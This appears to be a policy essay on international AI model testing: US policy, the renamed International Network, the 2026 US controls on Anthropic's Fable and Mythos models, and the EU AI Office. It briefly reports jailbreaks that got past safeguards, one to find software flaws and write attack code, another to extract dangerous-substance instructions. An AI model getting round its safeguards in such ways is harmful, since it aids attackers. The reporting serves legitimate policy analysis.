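On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. The plan has three pillars, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026): innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), presents AI as a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

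The White House's AI Action Plan still supports government testing. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the section on evaluating frontier models first. The administration accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks to national security, including from cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that the plan has CAISI work with frontier developers to evaluate those risks and with industry to prepare for AI-related security incidents.

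The Trump administration kept testing AI but changed the purpose. Under Biden, testing was part of making AI safe, which American officials described as a goal shared with other countries. The Trump administration used it to protect the country and to learn how far ahead American companies were. Both administrations wanted the United States to lead. Harris had said in 2023 that it would lead in setting international rules for AI, and "dominance" is a blunter word for a similar aim. Neither aim fits easily with a center in which the United States would have one vote among ten.

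### The Network's new name

In early December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting of the Network's members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The members confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its purpose also narrowed. The 2024 mission statement set out four areas of work, but after San Diego, UK AISI described one aim, to strengthen the science behind evaluation. Some of the older concerns remained as part of evaluation methods, such as the agreement that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

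A narrower purpose could even have been an advantage for a joint center, because the center would measure models, and a measurement body is easier to defend in Washington than one with "safety" in its name. But the members had a more modest aim, to agree on how evaluators should work, wherever they are. They also left open what information evaluators should share, and a joint center could hardly start without settling that.

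No published source names the member that asked for the name change. Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, saw a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government gave much the same reason, adding that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the British institute's director, wrote of a "shared commitment" to rigorous evidence.

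Circumstantial evidence suggests that the two largest members, Britain and the United States, were behind the name change. Both had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier in the year. One of them hosted the meeting, and the other was made coordinator there. Other members did not share this wish, since Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes under that name in July 2026, when UK AISI listed their essays. A reasonable guess is that the United States wanted the word removed and Britain readily agreed. Alternatively, the members may have chosen a name that would let the United States stay, without being asked to.

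### Did the United States withdraw?

The United States has no recorded role in the third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents. This absence is the main evidence for the view that Washington turned against AI safety and pulled out of joint testing in 2025, but seven other members, including Canada and France, also missed one of the three exercises.

This comparison is a little too favorable to the United States, because the first two exercises began under Biden. The United States missed the agent exercise, the only one that the members ran entirely under Trump. But the Network published that exercise in July 2025, so the preparation probably fell in the months when the institute was waiting for the results of Trump's review and then for Lutnick's decision, and an agency in that position might well skip a voluntary exercise. Without a later exercise to compare, nobody can tell whether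 the United States stayed away as a matter of policy or because of the institute's uncertain position at the time.

Other evidence counts against a withdrawal. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guide became the basis of the Network's best-practice document. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network, although CAISI did not yet have that name in 2024. A government that wanted to leave the Network would be unlikely to claim credit for founding it. NIST said the United States was taking part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests there. The United States stayed in to shape the standards, roughly as the Action Plan would suggest.

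### What the change can explain

Britain and the United States chose national institutes in the autumn of 2023, fifteen months before Trump took office, so the 2025 change in US policy cannot explain that choice. Nor can it easily explain the Network's loose design, because governments had already settled for cooperation between separate institutes at Seoul in May 2024, before anyone knew who would win the US election. One could still argue that the members kept their mission statement vague because they wrote it after the election and expected trouble from the next administration.

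The change is a better explanation for why the Network did not grow into something stronger. The American institute had led the pilot and hosted the launch, but half a year later it had instructions to guard against foreign regulation. Other governments could no longer assume that Washington would support a more ambitious plan. But evidence from 2024 suggests that a different administration might not have gone much further. Under Biden, the American institute tested unreleased models jointly with only the British institute, and the Network's founding text did not mention shared access to models. If Biden's policy had continued, there would probably have been more joint exercises, but a joint center with its own access to models seems unlikely.

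The nine other members could also have gone ahead without the United States. Britain had a far larger testing budget than the United States, and American policy did not cut it off from the companies in 2025. In December, Beaumont reported that developers were still cooperating with his institute. The British could have proposed a common testing team with Japan, Canada, the EU and the rest, at least for models with public weights, and invited the Americans to join later. They became the coordinator instead. The orders and restrictions of 2026 made American consent matter much more, but they came too late to explain that choice.

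The 2025 change may do more lasting damage by showing how easily a government can redirect its institute. Lutnick changed the American institute's purpose with a press statement. Governments could open their institutes quickly in 2023 because they did not need treaties or legislation, but for the same reason the next minister can change what the institutes do. Any state that puts money into a center dependent on American models has to consider that the American administration changes every four or eight years. Some members of Congress want to establish the institute in law. A draft bill of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. That would make the American institute harder to abolish but would not make it international.

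## American control over foreign access to frontier models in 2026

In 2025 the US government changed the purpose of its own testers but did not restrict foreign testers. Britain's institute, UK AISI, kept testing unreleased American models under its own agreements with the companies. In 2026 the US government began deciding which foreigners could use or test those models. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals worldwide, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI. Officials defended both decisions on grounds of national security, which is also the best reason for governments to test models on their own.

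### Why testers keep secrets

Testers need to know where real attackers get stuck, and intelligence agencies learn much of this from informants and intercepted messages. A well-aimed test question can reveal this information. If a government asks a model for help with one particular step in making a pathogen, the question hints that this step usually stops terrorist groups. Governments therefore keep both the questions and detailed scores secret, since a list of the steps where a model was useful is nearly a list of the questions.

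An intelligence agency usually expects a partner to ask before passing its information to a third country. In a center with ten members, it would contribute only what it was willing to show all the others. Each new member would bring money and staff but might also reduce how much the others shared. Two or three longtime allies would face this problem much less.

Test results, especially jailbreaks, can also help attackers directly. Security researchers have dealt with this for decades by warning a product's maker before publishing a flaw. Testers can also share how serious a flaw is without describing it. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on one for software flaws. A joint center could share the severity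 rating with its members and the jailbreak prompt only with the developer.

A third worry is that a testing center could be used to steal a model. A center that queries a model remotely never holds its weights, but this leaves a smaller risk called distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as DeepSeek, doing this. The danger seems manageable, though, because a developer can count and cap a center's questions.

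The head start that early access gives is a harder problem. Whoever first has a model that finds unknown software flaws can repair their own systems before anyone else has the same tool. An intelligence agency could also use the flaws against foreign systems, although no American official has given that as a reason for restricting access. Better security at a joint center would not solve this problem, because sharing access even with completely trustworthy allies would end the head start over them.

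### Classified testing and the June order

The American institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024, the same month it hosted the launch of the Network. The taskforce brought in the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments. The energy department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it knows things about them that a civilian standards agency does not. The institute thus had the Network for methods that ten governments could share and TRAINS for knowledge that they could not. It made this division under Biden, before policy changed in 2025. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a report from May 2026, described a multi-agency task force as new, but the task force was probably TRAINS with more publicity.

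On 2 June 2026 Trump went further with *Executive Order 14409*, on AI innovation and security, published in the Federal Register. It set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other security officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm's summary does not list allied governments among the possible recipients.

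The main term for developers in the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity is that they may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners" (IAPP, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

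The order therefore gave the American government access first and trusted partners second. Suppose the Americans use their full 30 days and a foreign institute needs another 30 to run its tests and repeat those with surprising results. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it can test the model while the other partners are trying it, without causing any delay. Otherwise, the developer must either hold the model back for a second month or let the institute test it after release. Few companies would give a rival an extra month, so an institute that isn't a trusted partner would usually test the model too late to affect its release.

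The government and the developers choose trusted partners together, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the lack of public criteria. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and having NIST publish criteria for partners. UK AISI would also be well qualified to provide an outside check, but it would need access to the classified test, and the NSA would have to want a foreign review.

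The order required officials to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. On 4 August the White House met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to discuss it. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized the framework, while Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the companies were reviewing a draft. The White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part.

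Governments whose institutes were waiting behind the Americans for access could not read the review's rules, though outsiders know a few of its features. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the review covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent joint comments on a draft, and that the White House agreed not to interfere when developers compare versions of a model during development.

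The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners to whom they offer their most capable models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos was Anthropic's strongest model for hacking, and Fable was the version for the general public, with more safeguards. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lawyers at Spencer Fane estimated that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly,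 so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, used it to find software flaws, and had it write code to demonstrate an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this was serious, writing that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

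Lutnick's letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he gave a broader reason than the jailbreak, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on one provision that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a license when the department sees such a risk, and another that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

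Lawyers doubted that either provision reached so far. The risk concerned a few hostile countries, yet the license requirement covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a foreigner's prompt probably isn't an export at all, because the user sees only an answer and never the weights, design or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model from its answers. But export rules do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work back from the program to its source code.

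Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

Congress also received little information. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what tests he had relied on and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the department's head of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026). By then Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, a week after a customer with employees in Canada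 sued on 23 June.

His reading of the law would be very awkward for a joint testing center, even if a court later rejected it. Ho and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a center could reassure developers by querying models remotely instead of holding copies. Lutnick's letter required an export license for a foreigner's remote access to a model. Putting the center in Washington would not have avoided the problem, because the rule also applied to foreigners in the United States. Staff from the other member states would have needed a license, and the department could have revoked it in an evening.

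### How the June controls ended

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Sam Altman called this "not our preferred long term model".

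On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on standards for present and future releases. It also promised to give the government access before release and computing power for joint research. CAISI tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the department set no criteria for bringing it back and promised no notice or appeal.

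The American government had more access after the episode than before, and its allies gained nothing. In Britain, the minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including how to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The minister replied that testing had allowed the government to advise companies on protecting themselves, and that Britain was "in touch" with Washington. Britain's testers had known the models' weaknesses before the public did, but their government could not stop the release or prevent the withdrawal.

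The Dutch government was franker about its position. Members of parliament had asked what the country would do if Washington cut off access again. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, replied on 31 August in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* that the Netherlands had received no warning and that no European model was as good as Fable or Mythos. She thought the direct damage to Dutch business was small because companies could still use other strong models, but that a similar decision might do more harm in future.

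### The block on British testers

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had not tested, to selected American organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without the institute's pre-release evaluation. British officials told the Financial Times that the move pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

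Politico reported a different explanation on 24 September, two days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models. According to a Greek account of its story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to make American systems safe before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

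It is unclear when that policy began. The case of Mythos 5.1 suggests 1 September or earlier, but de Zoete told the committee that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, also in September. The White House may not yet have made its request to OpenAI, or American agencies may have finished testing Astra early enough for Britain to test it before release. The second explanation would fit the policy as the official described it, and would mean that Britain's access to a model before release depended on how quickly the Americans finished their tests.

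*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the length of the block at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. If the block began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

Nobody named a legal basis for the request. The June order did not authorize compulsory clearance, and the White House did not announce another order. A company could refuse and risk the administration's anger. But Anthropic knew by then how much a letter from the Commerce Department could hurt its business within 90 minutes, and the department could declare that the company had broken the promises it was operating under. Because of that threat, the White House didn't need a law to put pressure on the company.

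The block ended on equally informal terms. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House gave way after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the result as permission for developers to give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, though they don't have to. Reports of the deal mention no written agreement and leave open whether American agencies will still go first.

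Narayan announced the news in a speech on 12 October and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg pressed him on how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether its access was permanent (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

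The block does not fit the secrecy explanation well. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only months earlier. If Washington had been worried about leaks, Britain should have been one of the last countries to lose access. The official quoted by Politico did not mention leaks, and said that American systems came first and that the companies were American. Secrecy explains quite well why ten governments do not share their most sensitive tests, but the September request had more to do with America's head start, which was a reason to block even allies that keep secrets well.

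UK AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. In July 2025, a minister answered a parliamentary question about such powers by saying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help against a reluctant company but much less against a reluctant American government. If the American government banned a developer from sharing a model that Britain required it to submit for testing, the developer would probably obey the ban and delay its British release, because it has far more to lose at home.

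### Would a joint center have fared better?

A joint center would have needed the same permission for American models, and might have found it harder to get. Lutnick said he feared the models would reach hostile intelligence services. Each additional member state would add staff and networks through which that could happen, so Washington would judge the center by the member it trusted least. Britain also recovered its access because one minister could lobby for a single institute, whereas ten governments sharing a center would first have had to agree on what to offer in return.

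Dependence on Washington is also an argument for pooling. When the White House cut off Britain, it risked annoying one ally. Cutting off a center owned by Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU would annoy all four, and they could respond together. A developer might give up selling in Britain to avoid a British testing requirement, but it would be unlikely to give up all four markets. A center could also keep working during a cutoff by testing European models and any others whose weights anyone can download, since American officials cannot withdraw those weights once they are released. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that open models were coming close to the most advanced ones.

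The argument is a good one, but the governments that felt the dependence most drew other conclusions from it. The Dutch government promised to work with EU partners and like-minded middle powers on access to AI. For testing, it was studying the option of a national safety institute like Britain's. It had expressed conditional interest in a joint project led by France and Germany with the European Commission, but that project is meant to build advanced models. In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for a British AI model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended that the British institute support domestic testing companies and do more research that does not rely on early access.

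A country that loses access to a model loses a tool for its businesses and its cyber defenses, and a good report on that model would do little to make up for the loss. Spending on a European model might replace the tool, while spending on a testing center would provide knowledge and perhaps some bargaining power but leave the models under American control.

Britain's own incentives are the larger obstacle. It has the best-funded institute, so a joint center without it would start with much less expertise. Bloomberg described the access that Narayan had won back as preferential. Sharing that access with nine other governments would end Britain's advantage, and the White House might not allow it. The countries with the most to gain from pooling, such as the Netherlands, have no early access to contribute. Britain does have early access, but it was reminded in October how easily it could lose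 it.

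## The European Union's AI Office: a shared evaluator for 27 states

The EU's AI Office, shared by 27 member states, is the closest thing to a joint testing center that governments have built. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up inside one of its own departments in 2024 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had the legal power to demand access to frontier models and test them. There is no public sign that it had completed an evaluation of its own by early December.

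### What the law lets the Commission do

Under the Act, developers do the testing and the Commission checks it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, try to find its weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Publishing the model under an open license does not exempt the developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers have extra time to comply for models that were already on the market.

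If the Commission doubts that a developer is complying, it can act through the Office in three ways:

- It can request documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). It can demand remote querying or deeper access, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
- It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).

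A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading information can also face a fine. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

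The Office does not routinely test models before release. Developers do not have to submit a model and wait for a result, and the Office needs a reason to evaluate one. The Act also covers only models that developers place on the EU market, so the Office probably could not evaluate Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September to selected American organizations.

### What the Office has built and used

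The Commission announced in 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The EU's common budget pays for them. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million, close to the American institute's yearly budget, to outside specialists who would help it assess risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

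The Office first used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU.

It is also a little unclear who received the requests. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The other covered safety, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations,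 and Mondaq gives no number for it. According to cash.ch, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, for information. If Mondaq is right, most of the August requests had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

The Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when such a request concerns an AI system the Office supervises, a company need not answer but risks a fine if its answer is wrong or misleading. If the same applies to models, the Office began with its least coercive tool. Mätzler found the requests less simple than the title suggested and noted that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

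The Commission is still building its capacity to run tests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Before August, the Office had also taken part in the Network's exercises and had run models once, in the hacking strand.

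The Commission is also considering how outsiders could do more of the work. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's models, staff and documents much as employees would. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asked how long such evaluators should stay, on what grounds a developer might delay publication of their findings, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. An earlier workshop, covered in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dealt with evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Office may therefore end up supervising testers more than running tests itself, which would make it more like the consortium Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023 than a laboratory.

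| A joint testing center would have | The AI Office in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money from several states | Yes, through the EU budget |
| Its own staff | Yes, including many who are not testers |
| Its own computing power for tests | Under construction |
| Access to models | A legal right, for models on the EU market |
| Results that go to all members | No evaluation of its own published yet |

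The last row would remain uncertain even after a first evaluation. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission, but the Commission decides whom to investigate. The Act does not guarantee every government a copy of the findings. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that members reviewed recent capabilities and incidents on 18 November, but it mentions no test results from the Office.

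### Why 27 governments could pool here

The EU's shared evaluator was a by-product of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 mainly as a product safety law to stop the 27 member states from each writing their own rules. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and needed a body to enforce it. Dividing that job among national authorities would have made little sense, because the same few models were on sale everywhere in the EU.

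The EU already had the legal system it needed to create a shared evaluator. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, governments can adopt one by a qualified majority, and the EU's courts settle disputes about it. The Commission had also long policed large companies, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act. It could add an office to an existing department without negotiating a treaty, a voting formula or a scale of contributions. The ten Network members, from five continents, have no such shared laws or institutions as a group.

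The British and American institutes rely on developers' goodwill. The EU can rely on the size of its market instead, because few developers would give up the whole EU to avoid its tests. Market size alone does not explain why member states pooled their testing, though, since the United States also has a large market and still relies on voluntary agreements.

The EU also had few developers to protect. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) describes the French company Mistral as Europe's top model developer but places it behind its American and Chinese competitors. Even this small industry nearly changed the outcome. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, then settled for a compromise the following month. The United States, home to most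 of the leading developers, had even more reason not to put them under a shared regulator.

Pooling was slow even with these advantages. Enforcement began more than five years after the Commission's proposal and two years and eight months after the political agreement of December 2023. By then Britain had been testing models for two and a half years, so the EU's experience supports the speed explanation. It gives less support to the argument from immature science, because lawmakers gave the Office its powers long before anyone had agreed on how to evaluate a model. However, the Office now has to work out the methods before it can use those powers fully.

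### Why France and Germany have institutes of their own

Some EU governments built national AI institutes even though they had already pooled their powers to evaluate models. France opened one for AI evaluation and security in early 2025, about six months after the AI Act came into force. It works under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, together with the economy ministry, and draws on existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency. CEPA lists Germany among the countries that have set up institutes since the Network's launch, and the Netherlands has been studying the option.

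The Act helps explain this, because Article 2 leaves responsibility for national security with member states and excludes AI systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Office may test whether a commercial model helps with hacking, because the model is a product on the market. But it has no intelligence service, so its knowledge of real attackers depends on what national agencies choose to share. A government that wants to know whether a model threatens its power grid, or whether its army should use the model, needs advice from people who can read its secret files.

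The Office and the national institutes also have different jobs. The Office checks whether a developer obeys the law, while a national institute can study any model its government cares about and advise ministers in confidence. Each does something the other cannot, which weakens the idea that national institutes crowd out a joint one.

Some member states think the shared part is too weak. Before a November summit on AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Their letter suggests that two of the EU's most digitally advanced governments did not think the Office had that capacity yet. Hungary went further in an October paper. It proposed national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team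 of independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet and clear for secret material in advance. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that this "Frontier AI Safety Team" would be involved from the development and testing stage. Security clearance would address the Office's lack of threat information, provided the national agencies trusted the team.

The leaders who met in Dublin on 13 November gave more attention to another use of pooled money. They discussed how to finance European models and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). António Costa, the president of the European Council, said Europe needed significant extra funding to catch up. The leaders also discussed international safeguards for advanced systems, and Costa named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as forums for them.

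That dependence also limits the Office's strongest sanction. Withdrawing a leading American model would hurt European customers as well as the developer, and Europeans had just experienced such a loss in June, when Washington cut off Anthropic's best models. The threat is credible against a weak product with good substitutes, but the Commission would probably rely on fines against the best model on the market.

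In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still partly decide what counts as a "frontier" model or a safe one, and when they have tested enough, so the Office enforces the law using definitions over which it has little power. She proposes a public list of such choices. Developers would have to disclose what they decided on each, but the list would not require any particular decision. It would be cheap and would not require the Office to run tests, but the Office would still rely on the developers' own results.

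### Could countries outside the EU use it?

In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes this more modestly, as continuing existing work with like-minded partners. Neither text offers other countries a place in the Office.

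The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports that the EU welcomed Canada into the joint undertaking that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers at a summit in Montréal in late October. This is a precedent for Canada joining a pooled European body without joining the EU. Canada might gain a good deal from a similar arrangement with the AI Office, since its own institute has no documented model runs in the Network's exercises.

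Test results are harder to share than supercomputers, because companies are legally required to give the Office information and the Office has to protect their trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if both sides have agreed on adequate protection. But the British and Canadian institutes are not regulators, so the EU might need a broader agreement to include them. Outside governments would also have no vote on the rules, and an American administration that has told its institute to guard against foreign regulation might object to the arrangement.

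Countries outside the EU may benefit from the AI Office's work without joining. If the Office makes a developer fix a dangerous flaw, the developer will probably fix it for customers everywhere, because maintaining a separate unsafe version would be pointless. Those countries would get much of the protection, though they would not learn what the Office had found.

### Would developers tell a regulator less?

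Developers can confide more easily in a national institute that cannot fine them. OpenAI faced no penalty for the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. In the EU, the same report might lead to an investigation. For a company with a €20 billion turnover, even a 1% chance that a voluntary disclosure leads to the maximum fine has an expected cost of €6 million. Free testing might still be worth more than that, but the company's lawyers would want to review each disclosure first.

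Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave developers another reason for caution when she said that a company calling its own system very dangerous should naturally not put it on the market (cash.ch). Her position is reasonable for a regulator, but it also means that a developer that warns frankly about a model may lose the right to sell it.

Experience so far is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to evaluate its safety. Britain's institute has no power over companies, while the Office was about to gain a great deal. But the British institute also had years of experience with Anthropic's models and close ties to American intelligence, either of which could explain the choice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft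 and Mistral have all signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act, and Mätzler describes relations before August as very cooperative. The test will be whether developers still offer the Office more than the law requires after it imposes its first fine.

The Commission could reduce the problem by separating its testers from its investigators and adopting a rule against fining companies for flaws they report voluntarily and fix promptly. National institutes could also do the confidential testing, while the Office kept its powers for companies that refuse to cooperate. Under either arrangement, the Office would lose some information it could use as evidence, but it would become a more attractive partner for Canada or Britain, which want to know what a model can do and have no fines to impose.

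## What Chernobyl and two financial crises did to international supervision

Without waiting for a disaster, the EU gave its AI Office the power to evaluate models, but it could build on laws and institutions that the Network's members do not share. Other governments may need a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) uses past crises to argue that governments will probably not agree on how to govern AI globally until there is a significant disruption. It argues that in a crisis, leaders decide faster, find it harder to veto a proposal, and start to see coordination as a solution.

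Three earlier shocks are a useful check on this argument. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008, governments made new promises to one another but kept their own supervisors. Only the euro-area countries agreed to share a supervisor, in response to the euro-area crisis that followed.

### Two treaties in five months

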